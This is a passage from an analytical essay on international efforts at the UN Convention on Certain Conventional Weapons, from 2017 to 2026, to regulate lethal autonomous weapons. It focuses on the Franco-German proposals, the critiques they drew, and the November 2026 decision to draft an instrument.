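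Rubner disagreed, arguing that such a treaty would change little on the battlefield because the states ready to sign it had no intention of building autonomous weapons, or no means to. The Convention on Cluster Munitions had begun as an effort inside the CCW and moved outside for lack of universal support. By 2020 it had 110 parties, but the main manufacturers and users of the weapons had not joined. Inside the CCW, such states could use the consensus rule to block a treaty altogether. France's *Working Paper* (2024) for the CCW's annual meeting gives the official version of this argument, that only the CCW allows governments to propose measures that everyone accepts, including the "States likely to develop LAWS".

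This reply is incomplete because a single state can block a declaration too, and in 2017 the United States, Russia and China had all declined to support one. A voluntary text helps only if reluctant governments find it easier to accept than a treaty. Rubner thought that they generally do, because they can depart from it when circumstances change. But a government that accepts a promise because it can drop it later will probably drop it once the weapon looks useful, which is what the critics feared. Rubner argued more convincingly that states violate binding arms treaties as well, and that voluntary norms sometimes become customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

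Later events have not properly tested the complaint, because the military powers never made the proposed commitment. Still, there is little reason to rely on their goodwill. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026), an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the United States and China as abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare, and Ukraine as a laboratory for robot combat. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike on their own, though not yet widely. The critics were right that voluntary rules offer weak protection against such governments, but a treaty those governments refuse to join would not necessarily offer more.

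### The first step as the last

Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, attended the August 2018 session with a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control. He thought a declaration was a good first step, but warned in an interview for the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »* that some countries might support it "with the aim of making it the last step of the talks". The talks might then end without the ban that Germany had said it wanted.

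Defenders of the proposal expected the opposite. Rubner thought that early soft law could be a step towards a ban if states later found one necessary, and the German foreign ministry's 2017 timetable depended on this. Both predictions are plausible, because a modest agreement can give governments either something to build on or an excuse to stop.

France and Germany obtained a declaration of sorts on 26 September 2019, when their foreign ministers and dozens of others endorsed a text on LAWS at the United Nations in New York. The ministers did so in the name of the Alliance for Multilateralism, which the two countries led. They attached eleven guiding principles that the expert group in Geneva had drafted in 2018 and 2019. The CCW parties adopted those principles in November 2019.

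Under these principles, IHL applies fully to LAWS, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and states must check whether new weapons are lawful. Accountability must run through a chain of human command. Developers should assess risks and consider how to keep the weapons from hackers and terrorists. "Human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use complies with the law, but the principle does not specify how much interaction this takes or at what stage. States should also consider how the technology could help uphold the law, and avoid describing machines as if they were people or hampering peaceful uses. The eleventh principle calls the CCW an appropriate framework for the subject.

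Richard Moyes examined the principles one by one in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019). He wrote that France and Germany could present them as a political declaration and argue that they had kept their word, although the content had not changed. The first principle added nothing, since no state had ever argued that IHL did not apply. Moyes found the one on human-machine interaction useful, but only as a placeholder for more substantial work. None of the principles dealt with a commander who is formally accountable for a system but cannot reasonably answer for what it does because the army has given the system too much scope. A soldier with only seconds to supervise several gun turrets is in much the same position.

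The 2019 declaration was also weaker than the 2017 proposal on the most important point, human control. The ministers in New York asked for future weapons to be firmly grounded in international law and "state-control". Human control appears only in the attached principles, in the phrase "human command and control". The ministers called on states to contribute to the Geneva talks and encouraged them to apply the principles, but they promised nothing about their own armies.

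Human Rights Watch called the declaration unambitious. It was also ambiguous, because the ministers endorsed a "normative framework" that some governments understood as guidelines and others as a treaty. Yet Wareham described it as another step towards an inevitable treaty. Six weeks later, Sauer (2019), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, told a subcommittee of the German parliament, the Bundestag, that the Franco-German declaration had been a temporary aim. A proposal in Geneva to work out the normative framework in 2020 and 2021 had already overtaken it.

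Sauer's warning fits the United States better. In December 2021 an American official, Josh Dorosin, told the expert group that the best way to make progress was "the development of a non-binding code of conduct", and rejected a legally binding instrument. The Daily Star's *US proposes ‘code of conduct’ at UN for killer robots* reported that India also criticised the idea of binding rules. The Americans may not have taken the idea of a code from the Franco-German paper, but they used it as Sauer had predicted, as an alternative to a treaty.

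Nevertheless, the outcome Sauer feared has not happened. The CCW parties never adopted the American code, the talks continued, and support for binding rules grew. Human Rights Watch counted 29 states in favour of a ban in September 2019, up from 22 at the end of the 2017 session. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number supporting a legally binding instrument at 130. That is a looser measure than support for a ban, but it shows that governments had not lost interest in a treaty.

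### A code of conduct as a licence

The Nobel Women's Initiative, founded by women Nobel Peace Prize laureates, told the November 2017 session that a code of conduct was inappropriate and insufficient. Acheson recorded its warning that a code might legitimise research and development towards fully autonomous weapons. Rules on how to develop a weapon imply that states may develop it, and a government could then defend a new system by showing that it had followed the rules.

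One answer is that a code can forbid some weapons while regulating others. Another is that states hardly needed permission to develop LAWS, since no treaty stopped them. Rubner argued that soft law could set ground rules without restricting research into potentially beneficial autonomy. That argument was less reassuring, because the Nobel Women's Initiative objected to research too.

The 2019 texts lend the objection some support. The ministers took production for granted when they asked that the "production, use and transfer" of future weapons rest on international law. Moyes traced the principle about upholding the law mainly to the United States, and thought it tacitly endorsed new weapons as a way of protecting civilians. Moyes pointed out that commanders can already comply with the law, because they can always decide not to attack. France was more open about its support in 2024, when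 it wrote that autonomous weapons other than "fully" autonomous ones call for national measures "to support their development and use" in keeping with IHL.

However, the Nobel Women's Initiative had warned about fully autonomous weapons, so much depends on how that term is defined. Sauer defines it by function, which makes the Harpy, the forerunner of the Harop, already fully autonomous. France would probably put the Harpy in the class that it wants to support. If Sauer's definition is right, the warning has partly come true, at least in what governments are prepared to write. It is harder to believe that any army acquired a weapon because of these texts. Sauer mentions more practical reasons, such as operating without a radio link and speeding up every stage of an attack.

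### Germany's promises

The last complaint concerned Germany alone. In their coalition agreement of March 2018, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and said they wanted to outlaw them worldwide. The verb they used, *ächten*, has the same double meaning as the noun in the 2013 agreement. ECFR translated it as "proscribed" and Völkerrechtsblog as "condemn". Unlike the 2013 agreement, this one left out the words "under international law". On the mildest reading, a declaration condemning the weapons would have kept the promise. The declaration Germany was proposing came close, but it would have committed states to human control without expressly condemning any class of weapon.

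That same month the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots criticised Germany for following France, which was reluctant to back binding rules. ECFR's commentary also partly attributed Germany's caution to its wish for a common position with France, especially after the election of Donald Trump. Another reason was economic, as Germany was preparing an AI strategy and may have worried about limiting its options too early. At the same time, a public uncomfortable with military matters expected Germany to oppose the weapons. The commentary called the result "a position aimed at pleasing everyone".

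Sauer made the complaint more precise in his evidence to the Bundestag. The foreign minister, Heiko Maas, had repeatedly called for international rules to secure human control over all lethal weapons, yet German diplomats in Geneva were not asking for a binding instrument. Sauer recommended that Germany submit its own text pointing towards binding rules, and reconsider working with France if France would not support it. He also recommended that Germany write rules on human control for its own armed forces, which it could offer other governments as a model. Such rules would have effectively answered the criticism that Germany was promoting "sufficient control" without having defined it.

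Early in 2020 the Bundestag rejected three motions in which the Greens and the Left called for a binding ban. Rubner defended the government as a mediator between supporters and opponents of a ban, and argued that any agreement would be better than none. This is a reasonable defence of the declaration as a tactic, but it does not really answer Sauer. Germany could have sought a compromise while saying openly in Geneva that it ultimately wanted a treaty, as Brazil did. Of the complaints about the years up to 2020, this one holds up best.

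### How the sponsors' position moved, 2021–2025

In September 2021 France and Germany submitted a second joint text to the expert group, the *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021). It revived the committee of technical experts, citing their "non-paper" of November 2017, and proposed that governments use the committee to exchange good practice on weapons reviews. It added a commitment not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use lethal weapons operating completely outside a human chain of command and control. The two governments had called a prohibition premature in 2017 but were now proposing that states renounce at least one class of weapon.

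The two governments also defined the control they wanted, which they now called "appropriate/sufficient". Humans would have to understand how the system works, check that it is reliable, set its targets and its limits in time and space, and judge whether each attack complies with IHL. These requirements would be much harder to reconcile with giving a soldier two seconds per target. But the governments allowed exceptions. For example, operators should be able to switch a weapon off "unless technically not feasible", which could exempt the systems that most need an off switch.

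Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden's *Working paper* (2022) turned this into what diplomats call a two-tier approach. States would "outlaw" lethal weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. The paper dropped the committee of experts. It also dropped "sufficient" as a description of human control and kept "appropriate", the adjective in the American formula. The seven governments described weapons that cannot comply with IHL as already "de facto prohibited", so it is not obvious how much their ban would have added to existing law. They did not say whether states should make the commitments in a treaty or in a political text.

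In its paper of November 2024, France wanted states to "renounce and prohibit" fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as those acting without any form of subordination to humans, but it still opposed a ban on any other autonomous weapons. In 2016, France had doubted that any army would want a weapon with no link to its commander, so it was offering to prohibit something it expected nobody to use. Germany had moved closer to its own promises by 2022 because it was proposing to outlaw some weapons, but only those that France was willing to give up.

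By 2025 both governments were ready to negotiate. Two years earlier the CCW parties had instructed the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and the group's Dutch chair had been revising a draft, known as the rolling text, from session to session. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil delivered for 42 states, called the draft a sufficient basis for fulfilling the mandate and said the signatories were ready to move towards negotiations. Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, lists France and Germany among the 44 states behind the written version that November. The instrument described in the mandate need not be binding, however, and Automated Decision Research pointed out that some of the states that support negotiations have not explicitly endorsed a legal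 instrument.

### The decision of November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on 5 September 2026. The report affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, which the group had only listed for further study in 2017. But Russia and the United States insisted on cuts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the group removed references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethics, and to predictability and reliability. France and Germany had asked for reliable and foreseeable systems in 2021 and 2022.

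By then 76 states supported negotiations on the basis of the draft. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but the convention decides by consensus. On 6 November the Bundestag's research service judged in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) that a binding protocol was rather unlikely, given American and Russian opposition. The service was answering a member of parliament who, nine years after Germany had proposed a promise of sufficient control, still wanted to know when a human's part in the decision to use a weapon amounts to effective and legally sufficient control.

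The convention's Review Conference opened in Geneva ten days later. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations, but France and Germany did not sponsor the proposal. After overnight talks, the parties agreed on 21 November to spend the next two years drafting an international instrument. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a legally binding ban. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

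The parties left open whether the rules would be legally binding. According to ABC News, activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. In 2028, either government can still refuse to accept anything more than a voluntary text.
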